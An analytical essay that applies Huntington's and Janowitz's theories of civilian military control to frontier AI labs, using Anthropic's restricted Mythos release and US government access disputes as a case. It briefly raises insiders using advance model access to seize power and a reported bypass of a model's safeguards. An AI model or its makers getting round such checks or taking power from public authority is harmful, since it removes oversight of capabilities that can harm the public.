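# Huntington's and Janowitz's models of civilian control, applied to frontier AI labs

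## The problem both models address, and why it arises for AI labs

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected governments, rather than generals, decide when and how a country uses force. *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, and *The Professional Soldier* (1960), by the sociologist Morris Janowitz, each offered a model of what keeps a powerful army obedient. These two American books still frame much of the argument about how to secure civilian control. In 2026, people used the vocabulary of civilian control in arguments about frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Governments want these models and have some reason to fear them.

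### Feaver's dilemma and the two answers

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the underlying problem its usual name, the civil-military "problematique". A country raises an army because it has enemies, but an army strong enough to force its will on them can usually force its will on its own country too. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, therefore set two conditions: the military has to be strong enough to do anything civilians ask of it, and subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. Either condition is easy to meet alone. For example, a government can make its army harmless by denying it money and recruits, but the army may then be too weak to win the next war.

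A coup is the extreme case, and hardly anyone expects one in the United States. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, draws on Feaver's work to describe less extreme dangers. An army can drain the resources of the society it protects, pull it into wars it did not want, or resist direction and pursue its own interests. Officers can resist without violence. The historian Richard Kohn, whom Blankshain quotes, described officers who frame the alternatives to suit themselves, predict nasty consequences, leak to the press, or carry out an order in a way that defeats its purpose. They can do this partly because they know more about military affairs than politicians do. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the civilian government) hands a task to an agent (the military) that has better information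 and may want something different.

The democratic claim is that civilians are entitled to decide even when they know less than military officers. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, calls this "right to be wrong" the principal norm for democracies. He does not claim that civilians have better judgment, and he admits that the norm puts professional officers under strain. An AI researcher who thinks the government misunderstands AI is in much the same position as those officers.

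Huntington proposed a bargain he called objective control. Civilians leave a professional officer corps to run military matters, and the officers stay out of politics and obey any legitimate government. Janowitz thought that military decisions were political by nature, and that officers who lived apart from civilians might come to want different things than civilians do. He wanted officers to share civilian values, and relied on education, recruitment and everyday contact to bring this about. The Trebuchet's *Panel Remarks* summarizes his approach as "integration rather than separation". Both men relied on professionalism to keep officers obedient, but in 1996 Feaver doubted that it could do so under either model.

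The term "subjective control" causes some confusion. Huntington coined it for an approach he opposed, which was to make the military share the values and interests of some civilian group. Janowitz did not use that name for his own programme. His earlier book for the Russell Sage Foundation has a chapter on "techniques of organizational control", whose topics include command channels and indoctrination, but that vocabulary comes from sociology rather than from Huntington. Later writers linked Huntington's term to Janowitz's programme. Kasurak (2022), in *Huntington in Canada*, describes subjective control as making the military in the image of society, and Janowitz's programme clearly fits that definition.

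In both arrangements soldiers obey because they resemble civilians, so merging the two is understandable, but it obscures which civilians the soldiers resemble. An army that takes on the outlook of one party or class will be loyal to that party or class, whereas Janowitz wanted soldiers in touch with civilian society at large, for which "integration" is the better word. A lab whose staff share the current president's politics would likewise differ from one whose staff share the public's values.

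### Why the question reaches AI companies

CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that for most of the last century the Pentagon either built its critical technologies or tightly controlled their production. Private firms with shareholders around the world now make frontier AI. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the Pentagon buys access to AI without controlling it, so a few firms hold an effective veto over how the United States can use it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for a narrower worry, that a vendor that changes its policies, updates a model or withdraws the service can alter what an army is able to decide in practice.

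Those are a customer's complaints, and they cover only one half of Feaver's dilemma, which is how to get the agent to do what the state asks. The other half is what the agent could do unasked. Lab insiders (the leaders, researchers and engineers of a frontier lab) use its strongest models before anyone else does and know better than any official what those models can do. Some writers fear that insiders could use this head start to seize power. The AI company Anthropic's handling of a model called Mythos is a documented, milder example of the problem.

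### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, mainly because of the model's skill at breaking into computers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human steering.

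Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were allowed to use it only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the announcement, contains two details that matter for questions of control. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic was worried enough about damage to its own systems that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior before that internal release. According to a footnote, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for handling dangerous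 models, did not require it to withhold Mythos. Anthropic had brought in outside testers, including government organizations, and was talking to US officials, but the decision to withhold the model was its own.

In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one earlier model that its maker at first kept from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz also pointed out, as Feaver would have, that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws itself.

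The government soon wanted a say in who could use Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials at the White House on 17 April, while the administration was seeking wider access to the model. By the end of the month the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to widen access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* describes the same plan as adding about 70 organizations to the roughly 50 that already had the model, including the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials reportedly doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone. In Axios' *Washington has a new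 Anthropic problem* (2026), the company replied that computing power was not a constraint and that talks about adding organizations were under way.

The expansion went ahead on 2 June and was larger than the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of what the company called close collaboration with the software industry, the US government and its own partners. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

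A week later, Anthropic released a model of this class, Fable 5, to the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 had added safeguards, while its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, went only to selected partners, according to *Behold Mythos!* Then on 12 June the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. It told the company to cut off access for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, but did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

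The restriction was temporary, and the reason for it is still disputed. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards but gave no specifics, and that Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify the order. Press reports traced the warning to Amazon Web Services, an Anthropic launch partner that sold access to its models. If those reports are right, the state learned about a possible danger in one company's product from another company with a commercial interest in it, which left the state poorly placed to judge its agent. The agent's own knowledge was also limited. In the April system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

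The two-track arrangement has lasted. Anthropic followed with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it rates in their system card as its strongest models yet in cybersecurity. On 6 October it opened three tiers of access that security teams can apply for, and it decides who qualifies.

### How far the comparison holds

Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor who has held senior posts in the Defense and State Departments, gives the best reason for applying the theory to labs and also a good reason to distrust it. She is not Risa Brooks, the political scientist who wrote *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020). The framers of the US Constitution worried about the army because it had a near-monopoly on large-scale coercion, and scholars of civil-military relations have mostly kept that premise. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025), Rosa Brooks argues that it no longer holds. A ransomware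 attack on one meat company in 2021 shut plants that supplied a fifth of US production. Elon Musk stopped a planned Ukrainian attack by declining to provide his Starlink satellite service in Crimea. In 2025, with the president's backing and some help from AI, Musk's small team at the so-called Department of Government Efficiency took over federal payroll and personnel systems and gained control of whole agencies without violence. She concludes that the study of civil-military relations now gives only a partial view of the threats to democracy, and that understanding the rest will require new tools.

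If organizations outside the military now hold means of coercion, the reasons for controlling the military apply to them too, and a company with Mythos is an obvious candidate. Starlink is the closest parallel among her cases, because a private owner could withhold something that armies depended on. The government efficiency team is a weaker parallel, because its power was delegated by the president.

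Brooks's doubts come from the same facts. The old theory dealt with a military that had clear boundaries. She warns that if "military" covers everyone capable of large-scale force, neither "military" nor "civilian" means anything specific. This problem seems answerable for labs, because their payrolls and access lists at least identify the insiders. Her other doubt, about whether civilian control protects democracy, is harder to answer. President Trump dismissed a long list of senior officers in 2025, and Brooks grants that civilians were "most assuredly controlling the military", but she thinks democracy was in more danger that year. A lab that did whatever the president asked could add to that danger. So for labs, the counterpart of "civilians" has to be public authority as a whole, including the legislature and the courts. Even then, obedience guarantees less than the older theory tended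 to assume.

Some differences between officers and lab staff are plain without any theory:

- An officer works for the state. Lab staff work for a private company, which has investors and customers to satisfy.
- Every US officer swears to "support and defend" the Constitution, as Swain and Pierce (2017), in *The Armed Forces Officer*, explain. Lab staff take no such oath.
- The military chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, in the account that NDU Press (2017) gives in the same handbook. A lab's ends with its chief executive and board, whom no voter chose.
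- A researcher can quit over a decision and join a rival. For a senior officer even the right to resign over a lawful order is in dispute, and Feaver (2015) introduced a journal issue in which one article dealt with exactly that.
- The country has one military and several competing labs. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, as Lawfare notes.
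- A regular officer's commission requires US citizenship. Labs hire foreigners, and by Anthropic's account the June directive covered some of its own employees.

The lack of a chain of command probably weakens the analogy most. In Huntington's model, officers obey because someone has the authority to give them orders. No official has that authority over a lab without a statute, a contract or something like the export-control directive. Competition's effect on the analogy is harder to judge. It lets the government turn to another supplier, so no single lab's refusal is final, but it also limits what one lab's restraint can achieve. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

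Nobody appears to have published a sustained application of Huntington's and Janowitz's models to AI labs, though writers on related questions borrow the vocabulary. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, a commentary on the company's dispute with the military over permitted uses, Wildeford calls the military's authority over its own tools fundamental to civilian control and notes that Raytheon does not choose the targets for its missiles. That treats the lab as an arms supplier, whereas Huntington and Janowitz asked how to govern the people who use the arms. Rosa Brooks discusses Huntington's and Janowitz's books and AI in a single essay, but does so to show where the old approach fails. Any statement of what Huntington or Janowitz would require of a lab is therefore an inference by analogy from books about military officers.

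## Huntington's argument: autonomy in exchange for political neutrality

For most of its history the United States kept its peacetime army too weak to threaten anyone at home. It raised large forces for a war and dissolved them afterwards. Atkinson (2023), in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals*, explains that Huntington thought this habit had to end because the Soviet threat was constant and missiles had made the oceans a poor defense. The country would need a strong army for decades. In *The Soldier and the State*, Huntington tried to work out how a liberal society could live with such an army.

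### Outside threats and liberal values

Huntington argues that two forces shape every military. The functional imperative is pressure from threats to the country's security. The societal imperative is pressure from society's ideology and institutions, which in the United States meant liberalism and the Constitution. An army that reflects only its society's values may lose wars, but society may be unable to contain an army built only for war.

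How badly these pressures clash depends on the size of the threat and on what the society believes. Huntington thought they clashed badly in the United States. He derived the officer's outlook from the job, reasoning that people who prepare for war have to expect war, put the group ahead of the individual, and obey. He therefore called the "military mind" conservative, meaning pessimistic about human nature, collectivist and deferential to authority, not conservative in the partisan sense. He described American liberals as optimists who put the individual first and admired dissent.

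Huntington thought a liberal society could respond to its army in two ways, both bad, which *Democracy at Arms* (Owens, 2007) summarizes. When threats are low, the society practices "extirpation" and cuts its forces almost to nothing. When threats are high, it practices "transmutation", keeping the forces but remaking them along liberal lines until they lose their "peculiarly military characteristics". Huntington believed that transmutation could work during a world war but not during a rivalry lasting decades. He concluded that American liberalism would have to weaken unless the threat faded. The Cold War did not bear out this prediction, but his remedy for civilian control does not depend on it.

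### The three marks of a profession

Huntington's remedy starts from the claim that officers belong to a profession, as doctors and lawyers do. *Patterns of Civil-Military Relations in Democracies* (Andrews, 2008) lists his three criteria for a profession: expertise, responsibility and corporateness.

An officer's expertise is the "management of violence", meaning the ability to direct and control an organization whose main function is to apply force. Huntington left enlisted soldiers out of the profession because skill at firing a weapon does not count as this expertise. Responsibility means that the officer serves a single client, society, as an expert adviser to the state, whereas a mercenary sells the same skills to the highest bidder. Corporateness is the officers' sense of being a distinct body, which they maintain by restricting entry, requiring years of schooling and enforcing their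 own standards.

Armies have had such officers for only about two centuries. The encyclopedia article *Civil-Military Relations* dates their emergence to the Napoleonic Wars. Before then, European armies relied on mercenary captains and later on aristocrats, who mostly got their posts with little regard for training or talent. A Prussian decree of 6 August 1808 opened the officer ranks to anyone with the education, professional knowledge and courage for the job. Other countries copied Prussia's examinations, military schools and general staff over the rest of the century.

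### Who gains from subjective control

Subjective control works by increasing civilian power over the military. Huntington thought it was the only kind of civilian control available where no professional officer corps exists. He objected to it because "civilians" are not a single group. *Civil-Military Relations* makes the same point, arguing that two civilian factions may differ from each other more than either differs from the army, and that people who demand civilian control usually mean control by their own side. Huntington described three forms of subjective control.

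- Control by a government institution. In seventeenth- and eighteenth-century England, Parliament demanded civilian control in order to take the army away from the Crown. The king was as much a civilian as the members of Parliament were, so the real question was which of them would command. American presidents and Congresses have had similar quarrels.
- Control by a social class. The European aristocracy and middle class later fought over who should supply the officers, and each presented its own dominance as civilian control.
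- Control by a constitutional form. Many people assume that only democracies control their armies. Huntington replied that a dictatorship can do it too, with party agents in the ranks, secret police and rival armed forces, and that generals in a democracy can gain great power by lawful means.

Each form makes the army a tool of whichever group wins, so every other group has reason to fear it or try to take control of it. Huntington wanted an arrangement that no faction would have to fear. Under objective control, he wrote, the military's power falls to "the lowest possible level vis-à-vis all civilian groups".

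### How autonomy could produce both obedience and skill

In Huntington's model, civilians first recognize a military sphere and stay out of it. In Owens's summary, officers make operational and tactical decisions, while civilians decide policy and grand strategy. Within their sphere, officers advance by impressing other officers, so they have good reason to become skilled at their work and little reason to court politicians.

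Huntington argues that professionalism also makes officers obedient. Officers who define themselves by their craft see politics as outside their job, and taking sides would divide the corps and involve politicians in its promotions. Such a corps becomes "politically sterile and neutral", in Huntington's phrase, and has no reason to prefer one lawful government to another. Political interference has the opposite effect, because officers learn that their careers depend on politics. If Huntington is right, a government does not have to choose between an army that can fight and an army that obeys, which is the choice central to Feaver's dilemma.

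Huntington's historical evidence for the mechanism was the American army after the Civil War, whose officers he thought had become professionals because they were isolated from civilian life. Owens reports a later count by the historian John Gates which suggests that they professionalized without much isolation. Between 1867 and 1897, 17 to 44 percent of the officers on duty in established commands were serving in the East, the most settled part of the country, and many of the rest lived in cities such as Chicago and San Francisco.

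Huntington expected objective control to look different in different places. He combined three variables: whether a society's ideology is friendly or hostile to the military ethic, whether officers have much political power, and whether they are highly professional. He expected to find five of the eight possible combinations in practice.

| Ideology | Officers' political power | Professionalism | Huntington's examples |
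|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | High | Low | Japan up to 1945; Germany in the First World War; the United States in the Second |
| Hostile | Low | Low | Germany in the Second World War |
| Hostile | Low | High | The United States from after the Civil War to the Second World War |
| Friendly | High | High | Prussia and Germany, 1860–1890 |
| Friendly | Low | High | Britain in the twentieth century |

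"Hostile" here means at odds with the professional ethic. Huntington counted Nazi ideology as hostile even though it glorified war, because professional officers treat war as a grim fact to prepare for.

According to the table, officers in a hostile society can stay professional only by giving up political power, since they gain power by adopting the views of the people around them. In a friendly society they can have both professionalism and power. Cold War America was a problem for this scheme because it was liberal yet needed officers with a large say over budgets and strategy. Huntington's solution was for American society to become more conservative. Atkinson sees a paradox in the book, which opens with an army that serves any lawful government, whatever its values, and closes with the hope that civilians will adopt the army's values. The bargain is less neutral than it first appears,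 because it works best when civilians come to think like the officers who serve them.

### When an officer may disobey

Huntington went through the conflicts an officer might face and usually sided with obedience, though he allowed a few exceptions. In his view, if a government starts a war that its generals expect to ruin the country, they have to fight it as well as they can, because judging whether a policy is wise is the politician's job.

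- The order is absurd by professional standards. Risa Brooks quotes the passage, in which a statesman orders something "militarily absurd" that lies strictly within the military realm and has no political implications. In that case, Huntington wrote, "the existence of professional standards justifies military disobedience".
- The order is illegal. Officers should accept a court's ruling where they can get one. Otherwise they have to judge for themselves, giving weight to the government's view of the law.
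- The order is monstrous. Huntington's example was a command to exterminate the people of an occupied territory. Soldiers cannot hand their conscience over to the state, he thought, though conscience would rarely justify disobedience.

The exception for absurd orders is odd because it covers only purely military orders, and hardly any order from a head of government is free of political implications. On a strict reading, it almost never applies. But if officers decide for themselves what counts as purely military, it could apply very often.

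Atkinson, by contrast, argues that Huntington's exceptions are too weak. In his view, professionals have a duty to serve their clients but also a duty to stop them from abusing professional knowledge. Huntington gave officers only the first duty, and Atkinson compares the result to the "Nuremberg defense" of having followed orders. Huntington's exception for monstrous orders answers this objection only in part. He let soldiers refuse such orders as moral individuals but did not make refusal a rule of the profession, supported by training and colleagues, so each officer would have to decide alone.

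### The charge of circularity

According to Owens, Huntington's central claim is that a professional military obeys civilian authority, and a military that does not obey is not professional. No evidence could disprove the claim in this form, because a general staff that seized power would not count as professional. Risa Brooks, who credits the point to Feaver and other scholars, says that Huntington measured professionalism partly by the absence of political behavior, which he also wanted professionalism to explain.

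At the start of the First World War, the German officer corps had the examinations, war academy and general staff that other countries had copied. By the later years of the war, its high command was also directing much of the country's politics. Huntington listed wartime Germany under low professionalism, although one could also see it as a case of highly professional officers escaping civilian control. The schools and examinations had not disappeared in 1914, so his classification must rest mostly on the officers' political behavior.

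To make the theory testable, one could measure professionalism by something other than obedience, such as entry standards, schooling and promotion on merit, and then check whether armies that score well stay out of politics. But Germany then becomes a counterexample. A defender could instead make the weaker claim that professional armies are more likely to obey than unprofessional ones. That may well be true and would be useful to know, but Huntington claimed something closer to a guarantee.

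### Finer's objection

In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), the British political scientist Samuel Finer agreed that Huntington had built obedience into his definition of professionalism, and went further by arguing that professionalism in the ordinary sense can push soldiers into politics. Officers who take pride in their profession may see themselves as serving the nation rather than the government of the day, and may then decide that the government is betraying the nation. They may believe that only experts can judge the army's size, training and weapons, and fight ministers who disagree. They may also resent being ordered to police the government's domestic opponents, which they don't consider a soldier's job. Finer thought that a separate belief in civilian supremacy keeps such officers out of politics, and that a person can be an excellent officer without it.

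Risa Brooks cites Finer among several scholars who have observed militaries in Latin America, Asia and elsewhere entering politics to defend their autonomy. E-International Relations' *Fighting the Experts* gives an American example, the military's resistance in 1993 to President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Prejudice was widespread, yet the military never argued that gay soldiers would bring moral ruin. The essay contends that objective control had given officers a more respectable way to disobey, by treating the question as a military one on which the president was no expert. Finer had expected the public in a mature democracy not to support soldiers who defied elected leaders, but in this dispute public opinion supported the military.

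Huntington's defenders can fairly answer Finer that the professional ethic in *The Soldier and the State* already makes obedience the highest military virtue, so officers who went into politics for the sake of the profession would be breaking its first rule. But if obedience is a rule that officers have to learn, expertise and autonomy do not produce it by themselves. An army could have plenty of both without obedience, and so could a profession of AI researchers.

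### Risa Brooks's three paradoxes

Finer worried about coups and open defiance. Risa Brooks argues that in the United States in the decades after 2000, where the military is in no danger of attempting a coup, Huntington's norms undermine their own purposes in three ways.

The norms against political activity also make it easier, because officers who believe that professionals are apolitical by definition have little reason to examine what they do. Some favor resigning in protest when a president rejects their advice, and see this as an act of conscience. Brooks points out that a general's public resignation can rouse opposition and make a policy too damaging to pursue, which is a political effect whatever the general intended. Silence can have political effects too. When a president uses troops as the backdrop to a partisan speech, officers who think it improper to object will appear to approve.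 Huntington gives officers little help with these cases because he ruled out everything "political", without distinguishing party campaigning from thinking about how politics might affect a war.

The norms also protect civilian authority at the expense of civilian control. Brooks uses "control" to mean that civilians know enough to get what they want from the military, not only that officers obey orders. She quotes General Martin Dempsey, then the country's top officer, on how the two sides plan. Officers expect a clear objective and then design a campaign to reach it, while elected officials want to hear their options before settling on an objective. Officers who learned their role from Huntington tend to see the politicians' approach as bad leadership.

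Civilians can learn the same lesson and stop checking what the military does. In his first term, President Trump gave commanders wide freedom to order raids and air strikes and said that he was letting them do their job. Without disobeying any order, the command in Afghanistan began in October 2017 to keep secret its figures on the casualties and effectiveness of Afghan government forces, and in 2019 it stopped regularly assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled. John Sopko, the inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, said that almost every measure of success or failure was now classified or no longer existed.

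Brooks's last paradox is that the norms produce good battlefield performance but poor strategy. During President Obama's review of the Afghan war in 2009, General Stanley McChrystal and other commanders pressed for a large counterinsurgency campaign and more troops. McChrystal said ten years later that the war was the civilian leaders' responsibility, and that as a "technician" he had needed the troops to reach his operational objectives. Neither side took responsibility for judging whether those objectives would serve the president's aim of stopping terrorist attacks on the United States. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) links Huntington's influence to the country's failures in long counterinsurgencies. That claim seems too strong, since those wars had many other difficulties. But the division between political and military questions is clearly hard to draw in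 such wars, and Huntington soon saw that it had shifted. In *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963), he wrote that new technology and the strategy of deterrence had required new methods of civilian control and a new role for officers in making national policy.

### What survives

Owens accepts many of the criticisms, including that the line between the two spheres is blurred and that officers often misread autonomy as a right to have their advice followed. But he argues that the best parts of the theory do not depend on the rest. Even if Huntington was wrong about liberalism and the nineteenth century, civilian and military roles differ, democratic theory requires the military to be subordinate, and professionalism matters. Following Feaver, Owens also argues that the book has outlasted its challengers because Huntington reasoned from democratic theory and his critics did not.

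Brooks grants that the norms give American officers a baseline of nonpartisanship, deference and battlefield skill. A defender of Huntington could add that some of the conduct she describes violates his rules. For example, generals who seek allies in Congress and the press are not politically neutral by any standard, including his. This reply is weaker against her second paradox, because the secrecy in Afghanistan came from officers running their own sphere and civilians letting them, roughly as Huntington advised.

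Huntington's case against subjective control has held up better than his case for autonomy. Richard Betts, a political scientist whom Atkinson quotes, still finds the case against subjective control persuasive in this century. None of these critics denies that an army belonging to one faction is a danger to all the others. They do dispute whether leaving officers alone makes them obedient, and Huntington offered little evidence that it does.

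### Four conditions for the bargain

Even on a sympathetic reading, Huntington's exchange works only under certain conditions.

1. There has to be a real profession, with expertise that outsiders lack, a duty to society that overrides private gain, and a body that can set standards and expel people who break them. Without it, civilians have nobody to make the bargain with.
2. The technical sphere has to be separable from politics. Otherwise civilians cannot grant autonomy without giving away decisions that belong to them.
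3. There has to be one legitimate authority to obey. Officers with two masters who disagree must choose between them, and the choice is political. Huntington, in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, an article of 1956, complained that the American Constitution itself obstructs civilian control.
4. The professionals have to abstain from politics, in public campaigns and also in the way they frame their advice.

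The arrangement also depends on civilians wanting it. Kasurak found that most Canadian officers accepted objective control as a norm, but that the civilians they dealt with never adopted it. Officers in that position may feel wronged by ordinary supervision.

The separable sphere looks like the hardest condition to meet for any technology that changes what states can do, because specialists narrow a government's choices when they tell it what is technically possible. *Civil-Military Relations* says that the usual problem in modern states is the place of expertise in politics rather than that of force, and it names scientists among the closest parallels to officers.

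### Who would decide what about Mythos

*Civil-Military Relations* gives a country's top officers three duties: to tell the government what security requires, to advise it on the military implications of its plans, and to carry out its decisions. If Anthropic had met all four conditions in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the equivalent duties would have left it to choose how to test the model, design the safeguards, monitor the partners' use and tell officials frankly what the model could do.

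The government would have settled the rest: whether anyone outside the company should have the model at all, which users should come first, whether foreigners should be among them, and how much risk the public should accept so that defenders can start work early. These questions are about who bears a danger and who gets an advantage, and knowing how the model works does not entitle anyone to answer them. Under this division, Anthropic could have recommended withholding Mythos, but the government would have decided. Anthropic made the choice itself and may have chosen wisely, but Huntington's model concerns who has the right to choose, regardless of how wisely they choose.

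The company's internal use of the model before the announcement is harder to classify as technical or political. Deciding whether a new model is safe to run on one's own systems looks like a technical matter, and Anthropic treated it as one when it held its 24-hour review. But giving staff access also gave a private group a powerful means of attack. Huntington held that commanders who make a decision on military grounds and then discover that it has political implications should let political leaders decide. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to take the question to officials as soon as it understood what the model could do, even if that was before the public announcement.

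The White House's objection to wider access in late April combined a technical question, how much computing power Anthropic had, with a policy question, whether the National Security Agency's needs should come before those of dozens of companies. Anthropic was better placed than anyone to estimate its computing power. Under objective control, officials would have set the priorities and Anthropic would have reported whether it could meet them. Officials who distrusted the report would have had few ways to check it, which is the weakness Risa Brooks found in the Afghan case.

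Anthropic disagreed with the June directive on foreign nationals, but it could not have used Huntington's exception for absurd orders, because a rule about which nationalities may use a technology is clearly political. Under his model, it could have advised against the order in private or asked a court whether it was lawful, but it would have had to comply in the meantime, as it did.

Under Huntington's division, officials would also write the criteria for the access tiers that Anthropic opened in October, since the criteria determine who gets a capability that could harm others. Anthropic's staff would judge whether each applicant meets them.

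## Janowitz's argument: soldiers who share civilian values and institutions

Huntington argued from history and democratic theory, while Janowitz worked mostly from data about American officers. The Army drafted Janowitz in 1943, and he spent the rest of the war analyzing German radio propaganda and interviewing German prisoners for the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency. In 1953 he brought a group of scholars, including Huntington, to Ann Arbor, Michigan, to discuss how to study armed forces. He published *The Professional Soldier* in 1960.

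For the book, Janowitz surveyed 760 generals and admirals and 576 officers from the Pentagon, and interviewed more than 100 senior officers. He also used content analysis, which classifies what documents contain. He concentrated on the military elite and on officers likely to join it soon. That sample suits a study of the people who advise presidents, but it leaves out most of the people who fight. It also has no comparison group of officers who had rejected civilian control, so Janowitz could not test whether the changes he documented in American officers made them more obedient.

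### Five changes in the officer corps

Janowitz put forward five hypotheses about the first half of the century.

- Authority: commanders relied less on rigid discipline and more on initiative and morale.
- Skills: officers needed more of the skills that civilian executives had, and the services contained more technical specialties with direct civilian counterparts.
- Recruitment: a larger standing force had to draw its officers from a wider range of social backgrounds.
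- Careers: more of the officers who reached the top had strayed from the prescribed series of posts and gained a broader view on the way. Hyman Rickover, the admiral behind the Navy's nuclear submarines, is an example.
- Political indoctrination: military teaching had begun to supply officers with opinions on political, social and economic subjects. The older code had expected them to be indifferent to such things.

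Janowitz wanted a definition of professionalism that fitted changes already under way. He had explained the causes in his earlier book, in a passage that reappeared in Air & Space Forces Magazine as *Military Mission* (1960). Nuclear weapons exposed civilians to much the same danger as soldiers. Complicated weapons required technicians with civilian training. Officers in a force whose main task was to deter war had to think about politics and economics. Politicians needed advice about new weapons, so they brought officers into discussions they had once held among themselves.

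These changes brought officers closer to civilians, but broad recruitment could not secure civilian control by itself. Officers from a narrow, well-placed social class had drawn their prestige from their families and from an ethos of service. Newcomers had less of either and might want more public recognition, so Janowitz thought that opening the officer corps to more people could make its outlook less democratic. In the preface to *The Professional Soldier*, he also warned that officers might mistake their technical and intellectual training for political expertise, and that frustrated officers could become politically disruptive.

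### Heroes, managers and technologists

Janowitz sorted officers into three types: heroic leaders, who carry on the fighting tradition; military managers, who organize people and equipment for war; and military technologists. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Military Profession, Professional Mastery and Military Thinking* describes the technologist as an officer who has also mastered, or is trying to master, a related discipline. Janowitz thought an army needed all three, in a balance that differed from rank to rank. He did not expect technologists to take over. He wrote that the services held engineers in high regard but still idealized the commander, who acts from patriotism rather than for money.

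Officers also disagreed about what war is for. In the 1971 edition of *The Professional Soldier*, Janowitz contrasted "absolutists" with "pragmatists". Absolutists see warfare as the basis of international relations and total victory as its goal. Pragmatists see war as one tool alongside economic and ideological ones, and want to be ready for limited wars. During the Korean War, absolutists tended to support General Douglas MacArthur's proposal to bomb China with nuclear weapons, while pragmatists were more willing to fight a limited war for political objectives. Officers who considered the Second World War in Europe a measured success were more likely to be pragmatists.

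This split matters for civilian control because, as Janowitz noted, it mirrored disagreements among civilians. Huntington had described a single "military mind", but Janowitz found something more like a pressure group with great resources and a serious internal disagreement. In *Decoding Morris Janowitz*, Travis (2020) argues that the same disagreement continued long afterwards, and that after 2001 the United States spent too much on preparing for the next big conventional war and too little on the limited wars it was fighting.

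### The constabulary force

Janowitz's "constabulary force" is an army organized around the pragmatists' view. His epilogue, as quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre, defines it as a force that is always prepared to act, is committed to using minimum force, and "seeks viable international relations, rather than victory". Janowitz had international conflict in mind, although the name suggests police work. If a clash between the great powers could end in nuclear war, officers had to judge what enemy leaders intended and how each military move would look to them.

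Janowitz therefore wanted political education to begin at the military academy and continue throughout an officer's career. He also thought the constabulary concept would give officers a new reason to accept civilian control. He seems to have reasoned that officers who see force as a means to political ends will understand why they need direction from the people who choose those ends. The concept was never very exact, and in 1974 Janowitz himself wrote that the book had expressed it only vaguely.

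### How shared values could lead to obedience

Integration begins with recruitment. If officers come from many regions and classes, no single group dominates the corps, and they bring civilian ways of thinking with them. Education teaches them how a democracy works and how their actions affect it. Everyday contact with civilians keeps them aware of public opinion and gives them less reason to see themselves as a separate group with its own interests. Civilians also oversee the standards by which the services train and judge officers, so the corps can't gradually change those standards to suit itself.

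Shared values and institutions affect what officers want, but they do not ensure that officers obey the government. Citizens with ordinary values resist laws they dislike, and an officer who resembles them might do the same. Janowitz relied on professional honor to explain obedience. In his account, officers obey and fight as professionals with self-esteem and a sense of moral worth.

In return, civilians have to let officers keep their code of honor, let them develop their skills, and understand the military's work. Janowitz thought that an officer accepts political control partly because "he recognizes that civilians appreciate and understand the tasks" of the force. He expected civilian leaders to keep frustration and a sense of injustice from building up among officers. When the military's part in policy was out of balance, he often blamed civilian leaders for failing to do their job.

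Janowitz also saw a limit to integration. He warned that trying to erase the difference between soldiers and civilians would create new tensions and "unanticipated militarism". He disagreed with the fusion theorists, who wanted to "civilianize the military and militarize the civilians".

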